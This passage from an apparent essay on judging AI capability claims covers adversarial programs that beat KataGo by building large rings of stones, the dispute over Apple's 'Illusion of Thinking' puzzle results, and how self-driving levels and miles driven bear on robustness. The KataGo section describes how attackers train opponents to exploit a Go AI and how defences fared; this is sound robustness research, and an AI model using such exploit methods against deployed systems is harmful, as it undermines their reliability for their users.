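In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. All the other adversaries in the table used variants of the ring. A person who can beat one variant can almost certainly beat them all, but a program trained on some of them lost to the next. The defences made attacks harder, and the program with nine rounds of training beat every earlier adversary. It also lost some ordinary strength, and the undefended KataGo of 2022 beat it in 66% of games at 4,096 visits. The ninth-round adversary, a far weaker player, beat it nearly as often.

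Later work has reduced the weakness without removing it. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues combined transformer layers with the older kind and cut an adversary program's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. Tseng and colleagues' evidence suggests that one adversary's low success rate is a poor guide to how well the next one trained against the same network will do. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result in a fighting game. Agents trained in two-player play were mostly harder to exploit than an agent trained alone, but people could still beat them fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and timing low kicks well.

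### Did KataGo ever understand Go?

Some people concluded that the programs had never understood the game. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of Wang's co-authors, said that the flaws might point to fundamental defects in deep learning, The Asia Business Daily reported. The best evidence for this view is a position that Tseng and colleagues built by hand on a small board. Black is winning, but the transformer program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When they broke the ring by swapping one stone, the estimate for White fell to 1.7%, which was about right. This comparison resembles Harding and Sharadin's test of whether an output responds to what matters in a task and ignores what doesn't, and the program fails it. The position refutes the claim that the program can judge the safety of a group whatever its shape.

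"Never understood Go" is a much larger claim, and anyone who makes it has to explain how the same kind of network beats professionals in nearly every other type of position. More search also corrects some of KataGo's errors. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which it had made a losing move with 1,600 visits, and with 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight of them. In five harder positions, a billion visits didn't help. A player in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* points out that human understanding has gaps too, possibly in other places.

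Large rings rarely occur in human games, so the weakness seldom matters unless an opponent sets out to exploit it. Wu writes in the same thread that he had already seen several programs misjudge such rings in 2020 or 2021, but nobody then knew that an opponent could produce them at will. Someone who uses KataGo to review their own games still has little to worry about. But once the attack was public, ordinary players could use it too. A popular Go teacher demonstrated it on YouTube, and anyone running a program on a public server could now meet a player who had watched the video.

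The dispute was partly about the word "superhuman". One blog post on the human wins was first titled *Go has been un-solved*. Its author renamed it after readers objected that a game is "solved" only when somebody has worked out perfect play. The new title said that there were probably no superhuman Go AIs, which is too strong if "superhuman" describes average results. Wu put it better in Scientific American, describing strong programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

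### Would a human expert do better?

Tseng and colleagues propose a standard called human robustness. Roughly, a program meets it if even an all-knowing observer could not find a moment when letting an ordinarily skilled human choose the move would reliably lead to a much better result. Every program they tested fails, because an amateur can defend against these attacks virtually every time.

This doesn't show that people would withstand the same kind of attack. The adversaries trained against KataGo, never against a person, and even when they played people they used KataGo's network to predict the replies. An equivalent attack on a professional would need a copy of that professional who forgets every game, never changes strategy and answers unlimited questions about what they would play next. Playing a million games against a person, at an hour each, would take about 114 years of nonstop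 play.

People also learn between games, while the programs in these experiments stayed fixed. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce one of the later attacks, and the program used the same network each time. A fairer contest would let the program update after each loss, a change Tseng and colleagues suggest as a future defence.

Go is also hard to use as a test of human robustness, because an opponent that beat a professional every time might simply be a better player, as strong programs already are. To show that it was exploiting a particular weakness, researchers would need it to lose to someone the professional beats, just as KataGo's adversary loses to players KataGo beats. None of these experiments produced such an opponent for human professionals, so we don't know how an expert would fare against one.

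### What a search can and can't show

Suppose KataGo had played a million ordinary games without losing a ring of stones. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on the rate of such losses in ordinary games would be about three in a million. That bound could be correct even if an adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo, because the adversary picks the positions. KataGo had been in wide public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

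Their search found a failure, showed how to reproduce it, and gave an estimate of the effort needed to find it. They could also try the adversary on other programs. Without further training, it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are high for a beginner-level player, since even the best humans almost never beat these programs.

Tseng and colleagues measure robustness partly by the least compute needed to train a winning adversary. A successful attack sets an upper limit on this amount, but a failed attack sets no lower limit, because another method or starting point might have worked. The original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), then suddenly found a strategy that worked against KataGo with heavy search. Researchers with less compute could have stopped before then and called KataGo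 robust.

The two separately trained adversaries in the table show the same danger. Both stalled against the program with nine rounds of defensive training, winning 4% and 5% of games at 4,096 visits. Anyone who had trained only those two could reasonably have concluded that the program was nearly safe at 4,096 visits. But the ninth-round adversary won 59% at the same number of visits, and 42% at 65,536, although it had never trained against more than 512. Evaluators who fail to find a dangerous ability in a model face the same difficulty, because another attempt might find it.

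## Puzzles of any size: does failing at ten disks mean a model cannot reason?

KataGo's weakness stayed obscure until researchers trained an opponent to exploit it, but anyone can find a weakness in language models by enlarging a puzzle they can solve. Researchers at Apple measured this weakness in June 2025, and their paper started a public argument about whether such models can reason.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without that working, compared DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-V3, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They preferred puzzles to exam questions because a puzzle can be made larger in small steps under the same rules, and because the exam questions may have been in the models' training data.

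| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 | 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents over a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Roughly proportional to n | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
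| Blocks World | Restack n blocks in a given order, moving only top blocks | Roughly proportional to n | By 30 blocks |

Each model had 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. A simulator then played the moves. Any legal route to the goal counted, but one illegal move failed the whole attempt.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models, or better. The reasoning models did better at middle sizes, but on larger puzzles the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. Near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues then put a complete algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy didn't improve, and it collapsed at about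 the same size.

They concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities" for planning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went further in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM. He pointed out that a bright and patient seven-year-old can learn the puzzle, and called it "truly embarrassing that LLMs cannot reliably solve Hanoi".

### One procedure for every number of disks

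You can move n disks to the third peg by moving the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, moving the largest disk across, and then moving the smaller ones back on top of it. Moving the smaller ones works the same way, with one disk fewer each time. If M(n) is the number of moves, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 and M(1) = 1, so M(n) = 2^n − 1.

The procedure is the same for any number of disks, so the claim that someone knows it is universal and covers thirty disks as well as three. This is why the Apple result is persuasive. If a model solves five disks and fails at ten, it seems that it never had the procedure and must have reached the five-disk answer by recall or imitation.

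But knowing a procedure that works for every n doesn't mean carrying it out perfectly every time. Most adults know how to multiply numbers of any length, but hardly any could multiply two 200-digit numbers by hand without an error. Harding and Sharadin want any account of capability to respect this distinction between competence and performance. A wrong ten-disk answer shows that the model doesn't execute the procedure perfectly at every size. Whether it is also evidence that the model doesn't know the procedure depends on how a slightly careless solver who did know it would have scored.

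### How a small error rate produces a cliff

Suppose a solver gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, and can't take back a mistake. It solves a puzzle with n disks with probability p^(2^n − 1).

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
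| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | About 0 | 1.7% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | About 0 | About 0 | 4% |

Each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success. A solver that manages 90% at one size gets about 81% with one more disk, then 66%, 43%, 18%, 3% and 0.1%. On a graph of accuracy against disks this looks like a sudden loss of ability, although the solver is equally accurate on every move. The same thing can happen in any long task, including software tasks, where one uncorrected mistake spoils the result.

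So an abrupt collapse can't by itself show that a model lacks the procedure. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) overlook this in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle and found high accuracy on small instances followed by steep drops, often of more than 50%. They had proposed that a model that truly follows an algorithm should decline gradually, whereas one that matches patterns should collapse. Yet they also give the formula above when describing the Tower of Hanoi, and note that it leads to a sharp collapse.

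### Output limits, scoring and an impossible puzzle

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days and attributed the collapse to the experiment's design. It credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

His first objection was about length. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the full solution to 12 disks but not 13. Models also cut their answers short before reaching the limit. One wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". An automatic scorer marks such an answer as a failure, just as it would an illegal move.

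His second point was that some River Crossing instances had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot all cross safely in a boat that holds three, and Shojaee and colleagues had scored models as failing those instances.

Lawsen also changed the question, asking several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. A correct program states the general procedure, so it is decent evidence that the model can produce that procedure. It is weaker evidence that the model worked anything out, because Tower of Hanoi programs are common in programming courses and the models had very likely seen many of them.

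Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this. A later version of their paper drops the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks and River Crossing with six or more pairs. Neither change affects the main result, because the models' accuracy had already collapsed at eight or nine disks and at three pairs. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the token limit, and suggests that models misjudge how many tokens they have.

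### What the replies leave unexplained

Compounding error doesn't fully explain the models' failures. Marcus reports in Communications of the ACM that Claude scored just under 80% on seven disks and close to zero on eight. The squaring rule predicts more than 60% on eight.

The position of the first mistake also indicates that the error rate per move rises with the number of disks. On eight disks, Claude's first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50. A constant error rate of about 1.5% per move would produce this, but Claude would then solve the five-disk puzzle only about 62% of the time, and it solved it almost every time. Claude also sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve disks but got past move 100 with ten, though a constant error rate would put the first mistake in about the same place in both. A solver that simply applied the rule would have no obvious reason to get worse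 at move 30 because there are more disks at the bottom of the pile.

Failures on the short puzzles are even harder to excuse. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time should complete an 11-move River Crossing solution about 99% of the time, but models mostly failed at it, sometimes by move 4. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that examples with three or more pairs are rare on the web. If so, the models relied on familiarity more than someone who understood the rules would need to.

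They also tested whether random sampling caused the failures by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, a setting that always picks the most likely next token. The model then failed completely at eight disks, where it had previously scored 18.2%. Random sampling was therefore not the cause, although a model without any randomness can still get a small share of moves wrong.

In the experiment that supplied the algorithm, the Tower of Hanoi prompt contained the actual recursive procedure, while the Checker Jumping prompt contained a generic search that tries every legal move and backs out of dead ends. That search doesn't tell the model which move to make next, so it is much less surprising that supplying it didn't help.

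Two later studies explain some of the remainder. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 a simple rule for each move, asked for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle, and shuffled the disk labels so that a memorised answer would be useless. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew. They found that independent errors fit such data poorly. In their model, small inaccuracies in how the network attends to earlier text build up together, and a wrong token appears once the total crosses a threshold. In a simple case of their formula, accuracy is

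a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)),

where r measures the noise. A model with 80% accuracy on 127 moves would then have about 33% on 255, compared with 64% if errors were independent. That is closer to what Apple saw, though still not near zero.

The other study, *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026), examined how often models give up. It ran six models on puzzles of up to 12 disks and used a panel of language models to check the working for statements that the task was too long to finish. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had abandoned the task in this way in 73% of its failures, and DeepSeek-R1 in 66%, although the solutions would have fitted within their limits. These were two of the main models in Apple's study, so Lawsen was right that stopping early mattered. But the figure was only 11% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose failures were nearly all wrong answers.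 These percentages are shares of each model's failures, so they don't show which models succeeded more often. Further training on solutions without such statements cut the behaviour by more than half.

Raju and Netrapalli take their result as evidence against a failure of reasoning, because the prompt gave the model the rule and left it nothing to work out. Apple's researchers count carrying out a stated rule, step after step, as part of reasoning, and by that definition the same data are evidence of a failure. The two sides agree on most of the facts, and their remaining disagreement is partly about what "reasoning" means. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science as "far from settled".

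### A million moves without a mistake

If small errors cause the failures, catching them should help. A replication reported by The Decoder split the Tower of Hanoi into smaller sub-tasks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but performance still collapsed at eight disks. In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues split the puzzle into the smallest possible sub-tasks in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* and solved 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

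Their system made a new call to GPT-4.1 mini for every move. The prompt gave the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move was of a different disk, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left the smallest disk where it was.

The system asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. It also threw away answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since a model that rambles over so simple a question has usually become confused. If the model is right with probability p, and all its wrong votes go to a single rival answer, a lead of k votes gives the whole run of s moves a success probability of

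(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its chance of a perfect million-move run without voting is about 1 in 10^456. Accepting a move only when it leads by two votes raises that chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs few extra votes per move.

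Solving the puzzle took at least three model calls for every move, or more than three million in all, though an ordinary program solves it almost instantly. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that using a small model saved thousands of dollars compared with other commercial models.

This refutes the claim that systems built from language models can't carry out very long procedures exactly, but not Apple's finding about one model answering in one go. It also provides little evidence about planning, because the researchers supplied the plan. The method requires somebody to already know the steps and what information each one needs. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, and leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can break up in this way.

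Voting also requires the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one at every step. This is a worst-case requirement, so high average accuracy isn't enough. Most of the million moves were easy, but one took 18 rounds of voting because the model kept mistaking the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. If that mistake had been slightly more common than the right answer, more votes would have made failure more likely.

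Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found this in Checker Jumping. They gave GPT-5.2 the winning strategy and, using a low reasoning setting, asked it for one move per call. The figures are the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Checkers of each colour | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One move per call | 0 | 36 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| With voting | 20 | 100 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| With voting and lookahead | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |

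With voting, the model nearly always solved the puzzle with 16 checkers a side and never solved it with 15. It was almost perfect on most moves, but with 15 it got a few positions wrong more than half the time. Different models failed on different positions, so the difficulty came more from the model than from the puzzle. Lookahead, in which the model writes out eight moves at a time and the system compares overlapping predictions, fixed most of the problem. "Solves the puzzle up to size n" can therefore be the wrong form for a capability claim, because success at 16 doesn't guarantee success at 15.

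Models in 2026 had more trouble with less familiar puzzles. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting solved 27% of 300 logic puzzles when asked directly, and 56% of a smaller set when it worked as an agent. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning went from 0.3% when asked directly to 30% as an agent. The gains are only approximate because the sets differ. Still, someone who saw only the 0.3% figure could easily have reported that Claude can't do such puzzles at all. These tests predate the strongest models of late 2026.

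### Underclaiming

Researchers were drawing general conclusions from particular failures before this dispute. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), the computer scientist Samuel Bowman argued that researchers, reacting to hype, had begun to overstate the limits of the best language systems. Some cited failures of outdated systems as if they applied to current ones. Others relied on test questions chosen because a system got them wrong.

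If a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly and a researcher builds a new test from the other 50, the model may score close to zero on it. The new test is useful for finding out what goes wrong, but not for measuring how often the model is right.

Apple's researchers didn't pick their puzzles this way, and they published the successes along with the failures. But lengthening a puzzle will eventually bring accuracy to zero for any solver that sometimes slips, including a person with a pencil, so a collapse to zero can't distinguish solvers that reason from solvers that don't. Some details do count against the models of early 2025, which failed on puzzles needing only 11 moves and made mistakes sooner when there were more disks. These results support a claim such as "these models apply rules inconsistently, even in some short puzzles". Four puzzles can't establish that "language models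 cannot reason", which is a claim about every model and every kind of problem.

Bowman thought that researchers who wrongly dismiss what AI systems can do lose credibility when they warn about harms those systems already cause, and leave people who believe them badly prepared if the systems improve. In 2025, anyone who needed a thousand correct moves in a single pass had good reason to take Apple's result seriously, but the conclusion that no system built on these models would get past ten disks proved wrong within six months.

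## Self-driving cars: whether "self-driving" means driving anywhere

Apple's researchers and their critics agreed on whether a model had moved ten disks to another peg, but people disagree on whether the taxis of Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, are self-driving. At the start of 2026, a passenger in Phoenix or Los Angeles could book a Waymo and cross town with nobody in the driver's seat. That passenger could easily conclude that self-driving has arrived, while Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to direct MIT's AI laboratory, rides in the same taxis and thinks nobody has yet delivered what the industry promised. Both can be right, because "self-driving" doesn't specify where a car must be able to drive or whether a person may help it from an office.

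### Six levels and their domains

SAE International, an association of engineers, publishes the usual classification of driving systems, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. It sorts systems by who does each part of the driving. In the table below, "fallback" means dealing with a breakdown or with conditions the system wasn't designed for, usually by stopping somewhere safe.

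| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human | – |
| 1 | System does one, human the other | Human | Human | Limited domain |
| 2 | System | Human | Human | Limited domain |
| 3 | System | System | Human, when asked | Limited domain |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited domain |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typical human could drive |

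The limited domain is called the operational design domain. It covers the roads, weather, hours and other conditions the system is designed for. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

A Level 4 claim is an existential claim with a universal one inside it. It means there is at least one domain where the system drives everywhere without a human having to take over. The manufacturer chooses the domain, which can be tiny. Driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades. Driving on open roads in bad weather at Level 3 is much harder, which is one reason SAE International warns against treating the numbers as a ranking.

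At Level 5, the manufacturer no longer chooses the domain, which must include every road and condition, within the car's region of the world, that a typically skilled human could reasonably manage. That still doesn't mean everywhere, so a Level 5 car may pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm or on a flooded road. A car can still qualify as Level 5 if its maker keeps it out of Canada for legal reasons, but not if it is kept out because it can't handle snow.

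Cars drive themselves in at least one city, even though no car can drive itself everywhere that people drive. Waymo can therefore call its service fully autonomous without claiming Level 5, as Engadget's *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* explains. SAE International objects to calling a Level 4 city service "fully automated" because someone who cannot drive would need a Level 5 car to make all the journeys that a driver can make.

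No level specifies a safety rate. The levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and they record what the manufacturer designed the system to do. SAE International doesn't think any set of tests could establish a level conclusively. A Level 5 system that meets a road it can't drive doesn't automatically drop to Level 4, so a single counterexample doesn't refute the label. A prototype with a test driver at the wheel also counts as Level 4 if that is what its makers are designing. Two Level 4 taxis could differ tenfold in how often they crash, and measuring that difference would take many miles of driving.

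"Self-driving" is not a term in the scheme. SAE International advises against it because people use it for cars with no driver present, cars in which nobody is driving, and cars in which software does any part of the driving.

### The Carmack–Atwood bet

In 2022 John Carmack, co-creator of the game Doom, and Jeff Atwood, co-founder of the website Stack Overflow, bet $10,000 for charity on self-driving cars. Under the terms in Atwood's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, Carmack wins if cars "meeting SAE J3016 level 5" are "commercially available for passenger use in major cities" by 1 January 2030. Atwood bet against him because he thought everyone was underestimating how hard the problem is.

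They defined their terms more carefully than most people do. "Completely autonomous" means that the vehicle does all the driving "under all conditions", except in natural disasters or emergencies. Once the passenger gets in and chooses a destination, the journey requires "zero human attention or interaction". "Major cities" means any of the ten most populous cities in the United States.

Even so, the terms suggest different standards. "Level 5" describes a car without geographical limits, while "available in major cities" sounds like a taxi service. "Any of" the ten cities has the ambiguity that Vendler studied. It could mean that one city is enough, or that the cars must be available in whichever of the ten Atwood names. "Zero human attention" could mean none from the passenger or none from anyone, including control-room staff. The table applies these readings to Waymo's operations at the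 start of 2026.

| What Carmack might need | Did Waymo have it? |
|---|---|
| Paid rides with no driver in at least one of the ten cities | Yes, in Phoenix and Los Angeles |
| The same in all ten | No |
| No attention from the passenger | Yes |
| No help from any human during any journey | No |
| A car that a member of the public can buy | No |
| A car designed to drive wherever a typical human could | No |

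San Francisco, where Waymo's cars are especially common, isn't one of the ten largest cities. Zoox, a smaller robotaxi company owned by Amazon, was then operating only in San Francisco and Las Vegas, and its rides were free, so it didn't meet even the least demanding interpretation.

Atwood has the stronger argument so far, because the bet names Level 5, and a city service with a limited domain is the standard example of Level 4. But Carmack's side could still win in an odd way, because manufacturers assign the levels. A company could design a car for every road in the country, label it Level 5 and start selling rides in Houston, even if the car still had trouble with some of those roads. Under J3016 alone, the car would keep its label, but it might fail the bet's own definition, which says "under all conditions". Atwood's post doesn't name a judge to settle the question.

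The exceptions also differ. SAE International excuses a Level 5 car only from conditions that a human driver couldn't manage, whereas the bet has an exception for emergencies in general. If a citywide power cut counts as an emergency, a car that can't cope with one could still meet the bet's terms, even though human drivers regularly get through junctions where the traffic lights are out.

### Brooks and "arbitrary" stops

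On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of technology predictions with dates attached, and he has scored them every January since. He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service "with arbitrary pick and drop off locations, even in a restricted geographical area", before 2032. He added that Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already pick up and drop off passengers this way.

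This prediction is clearer than most about AI. It is limited in advance to a geographical area, so a lack of service elsewhere doesn't count against it, and "arbitrary" covers the addresses inside that area. The comparison with Uber is necessary because no taxi stops at every possible point; a human driver won't let you out in the middle of a tunnel. "Arbitrary" therefore has to mean "about as freely as a human driver would stop", which is a matter of degree. Brooks also predicted that people would claim his milestones had happened when they hadn't.

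By January 2025 those people had a good case. Brooks, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of the date he had given. He refused to count it because there were "humans in the loop" and because the cars were less flexible than human drivers about where they stopped. He had invented a category, "hemming and hawing", for such cases, in which something looks like the predicted achievement but isn't what companies had promised.

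Brooks's evidence about the stops came from his own rides. A Waymo would sometimes drop him half a block from his house in the rain, although there was always room to pull in outside, and he couldn't change where it stopped. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) repeats the complaint after another two dozen rides. One such address refutes "it will drop you anywhere a taxi would", but it gives little idea of how often the problem occurs. It also doesn't show that the car is unable to stop there. SAE International notes that companies sometimes restrict a system's domain for business reasons, and Waymo may have chosen to limit where its cars stop, though the effect on the passenger is the same.

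Brooks's objection to humans in the loop is weaker. He argues that a car which can call on a remote human falls somewhat short of Level 4, but SAE International explicitly allows remote assistance at Level 4, and gives the example of a person in an office drawing a new path around roadworks. Brooks's argument about cost is stronger. He wrote in 2018 that his milestones meant sustainable businesses rather than demonstrations, and the company has to pay every person who helps a car.

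Critics accused him of changing his standard. In *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a Hacker News thread started by the user calvinfo, one commenter complained of "heavy handed rules lawyering" and pointed out that Waymo had reported about 10,000 miles per disengagement in California in 2024, which seemed good enough to count as self-driving. Somebody replied that the figure leaves out remote help, because a disengagement means a return to full manual control. The critic hadn't known this, and agreed that a car needing help every ten minutes or so wouldn't count as self-driving.

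Brooks included the condition about stops in his original prediction. "Driverless" may or may not rule out remote advice, and he didn't say then which he meant, so he would have done better to rest his case on the stops.

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) explains that by "driverless" he had meant "really driverless", but that he will now accept services like Waymo's when scoring a related prediction, that such taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. This change makes the prediction easier to refute, although his critics accuse him of doing the reverse. He still expects to be right, because Waymo planned to be in ten cities by the end of 2026 and would then have to reach 50 within a year. He left the "arbitrary" prediction at 2032 and did not explain whether remote help still disqualifies a service under that prediction.

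### What the remote staff do

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains that a car in a confusing situation can ask a person for more information while it continues to drive itself, and compares this to phoning a friend. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the company told Senator Ed Markey its staff had never driven the taxis remotely. Waymo said some staff could prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour, but that this had happened only in training.

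By contrast, TechYes (2026) reports that Tesla told Markey its remote workers occasionally drive cars as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. SAE International would call that remote driving, which it doesn't count as automation.

Advice may not be as separate from driving as Waymo's account implies. The newsletter Changing Lanes likens the staff to air traffic controllers, because the car's own software evaluates their suggestions before acting on them. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, replies that software can be "in charge" of driving without performing all of it. SAE International's J3016 partly supports him, perhaps unintentionally. It includes recognising objects in the driving task, yet one of its examples of mere assistance is a person looking through a car's cameras and identifying an obstacle as an empty bag. The standard avoids the contradiction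 by stipulating that the system performs the whole task even when it gets help.

The companies haven't disclosed how often their cars request help, which would be more informative than what to call it. Senator Markey's office (2026) accused them of a "stunning lack of transparency" after investigating. Brooks wrote in January 2025 that Waymo's cars were said to need help every one to two miles, and a year later that people believed it was every few miles.

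Waymo's staffing figures provide a rough check on how often its cars ask for help. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 vehicles that drive over four million miles a week. That is about 24,000 miles an hour, or 340 miles per assistant per hour. If every car asked for help once every two miles, each assistant would have to answer 170 requests an hour, or one every 21 seconds. At one request per mile, it would be one every 11 seconds. Those rates are barely believable unless most requests take only a moment to answer. One request every 100 miles would mean three or four an hour for each assistant, which they could handle comfortably. The figures rule out a human watching every car, but we can't tell from them how much of Waymo's reliability depends on the assistants.

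Passengers and bystanders also find it hard to tell when a person is helping the car remotely. In November 2025 Brooks stood in front of an empty Waymo three times to stop it squeezing past a delivery truck with a large load sticking out of the back. The car eventually turned round and left. He thinks a remote assistant told it to, but he was guessing from the way it paused.

### The San Francisco power cut

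On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Drivers there are supposed to treat a junction with dead lights as if it had a stop sign on every side. Waymo had designed its cars to do this, and by the company's count, which Brooks quotes, they got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a human to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at about the same time that a backlog built up, stationary Waymos blocked junctions, and the company suspended its service.

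A low average rate of help requests doesn't protect against a sudden surge. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one help request an hour at random times. The staff receive about 17 requests a minute. If one event makes every car send a request within the same minute, they receive 1,000. The success-run formula wouldn't have helped either, because the requests weren't independent. Millions of ordinary miles would have revealed little about what happens when the whole fleet meets the same problem at once.

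Waymo described the requests as a precaution from its early days and promised updates that would let cars proceed "more decisively" in an outage. Brooks interpreted this to mean that the company had left a debugging feature in its product and would fix the problem by removing it. If Waymo is right that its cars didn't need the help, they should manage the next big outage with far fewer requests. Until then, the 7,000 crossings are weak evidence that the cars can manage alone, since the company didn't report how many of them involved a human. Human taxi drivers would also have been slow that evening, but they could have made the decision themselves.

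### What "full" promised

Tesla has sold software under the name "Full Self-Driving" since 2016. In customers' cars, a person has to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and be ready to take over, so the software operates at Level 2, while SAE International reserves the term "full driving automation" for Level 5. A buyer could take the name as a description of the car or as a promise about later updates, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, encouraged the second view. Brooks writes that many people paid for the software because they expected their cars to work as driverless taxis when they weren't using them.

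In 2016 Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. In October 2024 he expected "fully autonomous unsupervised FSD in Texas and California" to start in 2025. Brooks counted 2024 as the eleventh year in a row in which Musk had forecast this milestone for the next year.

Tesla launched a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. In October Musk predicted 500 cars there by the end of the year, but by November he was predicting that the fleet would double, to about 60. He also wanted the service to be in six more cities by the end of 2025, and it reached none of them. In December there were reports of Teslas driving around Austin with nobody in them, while the cars carrying customers still had an employee on board. The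 empty cars could generously be counted as a start in Texas, but not in California. In mid-2026 Brooks still described Tesla's taxis as having a person on board or in a car following behind.

In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Full Self-Driving Capability" and "Autopilot", a simpler driver-assistance package. Tesla had published warnings that drivers must supervise the software, but in December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that the marketing was deceptive. It delayed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's sales licence to give the company time to comply. Tesla had already begun using the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and the department dropped the suspension in February 2026 after the company also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. The department had to decide what customers would take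 "full" to mean, but it did not have to measure how well the cars drove.

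## Self-driving cars: what miles driven can show about rare failures

Measuring how well a car drives takes a lot of driving, because the failures people care about most are rare. In 2013 there were 1.09 road deaths in the United States for every 100 million miles driven. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would take about 7,600 years to cover the average distance between deaths.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the think tank RAND, Kalra and Paddock used that rate to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are safe.

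### Millions of miles or billions

The least demanding test is a clean record. Treating each mile as a trial and solving the success-run formula for the number of trials gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln R.

With 95% confidence (C = 0.95) and the death rate for human driving (1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so R = 1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸), n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years to drive that far, and it would have to do so without any deaths.

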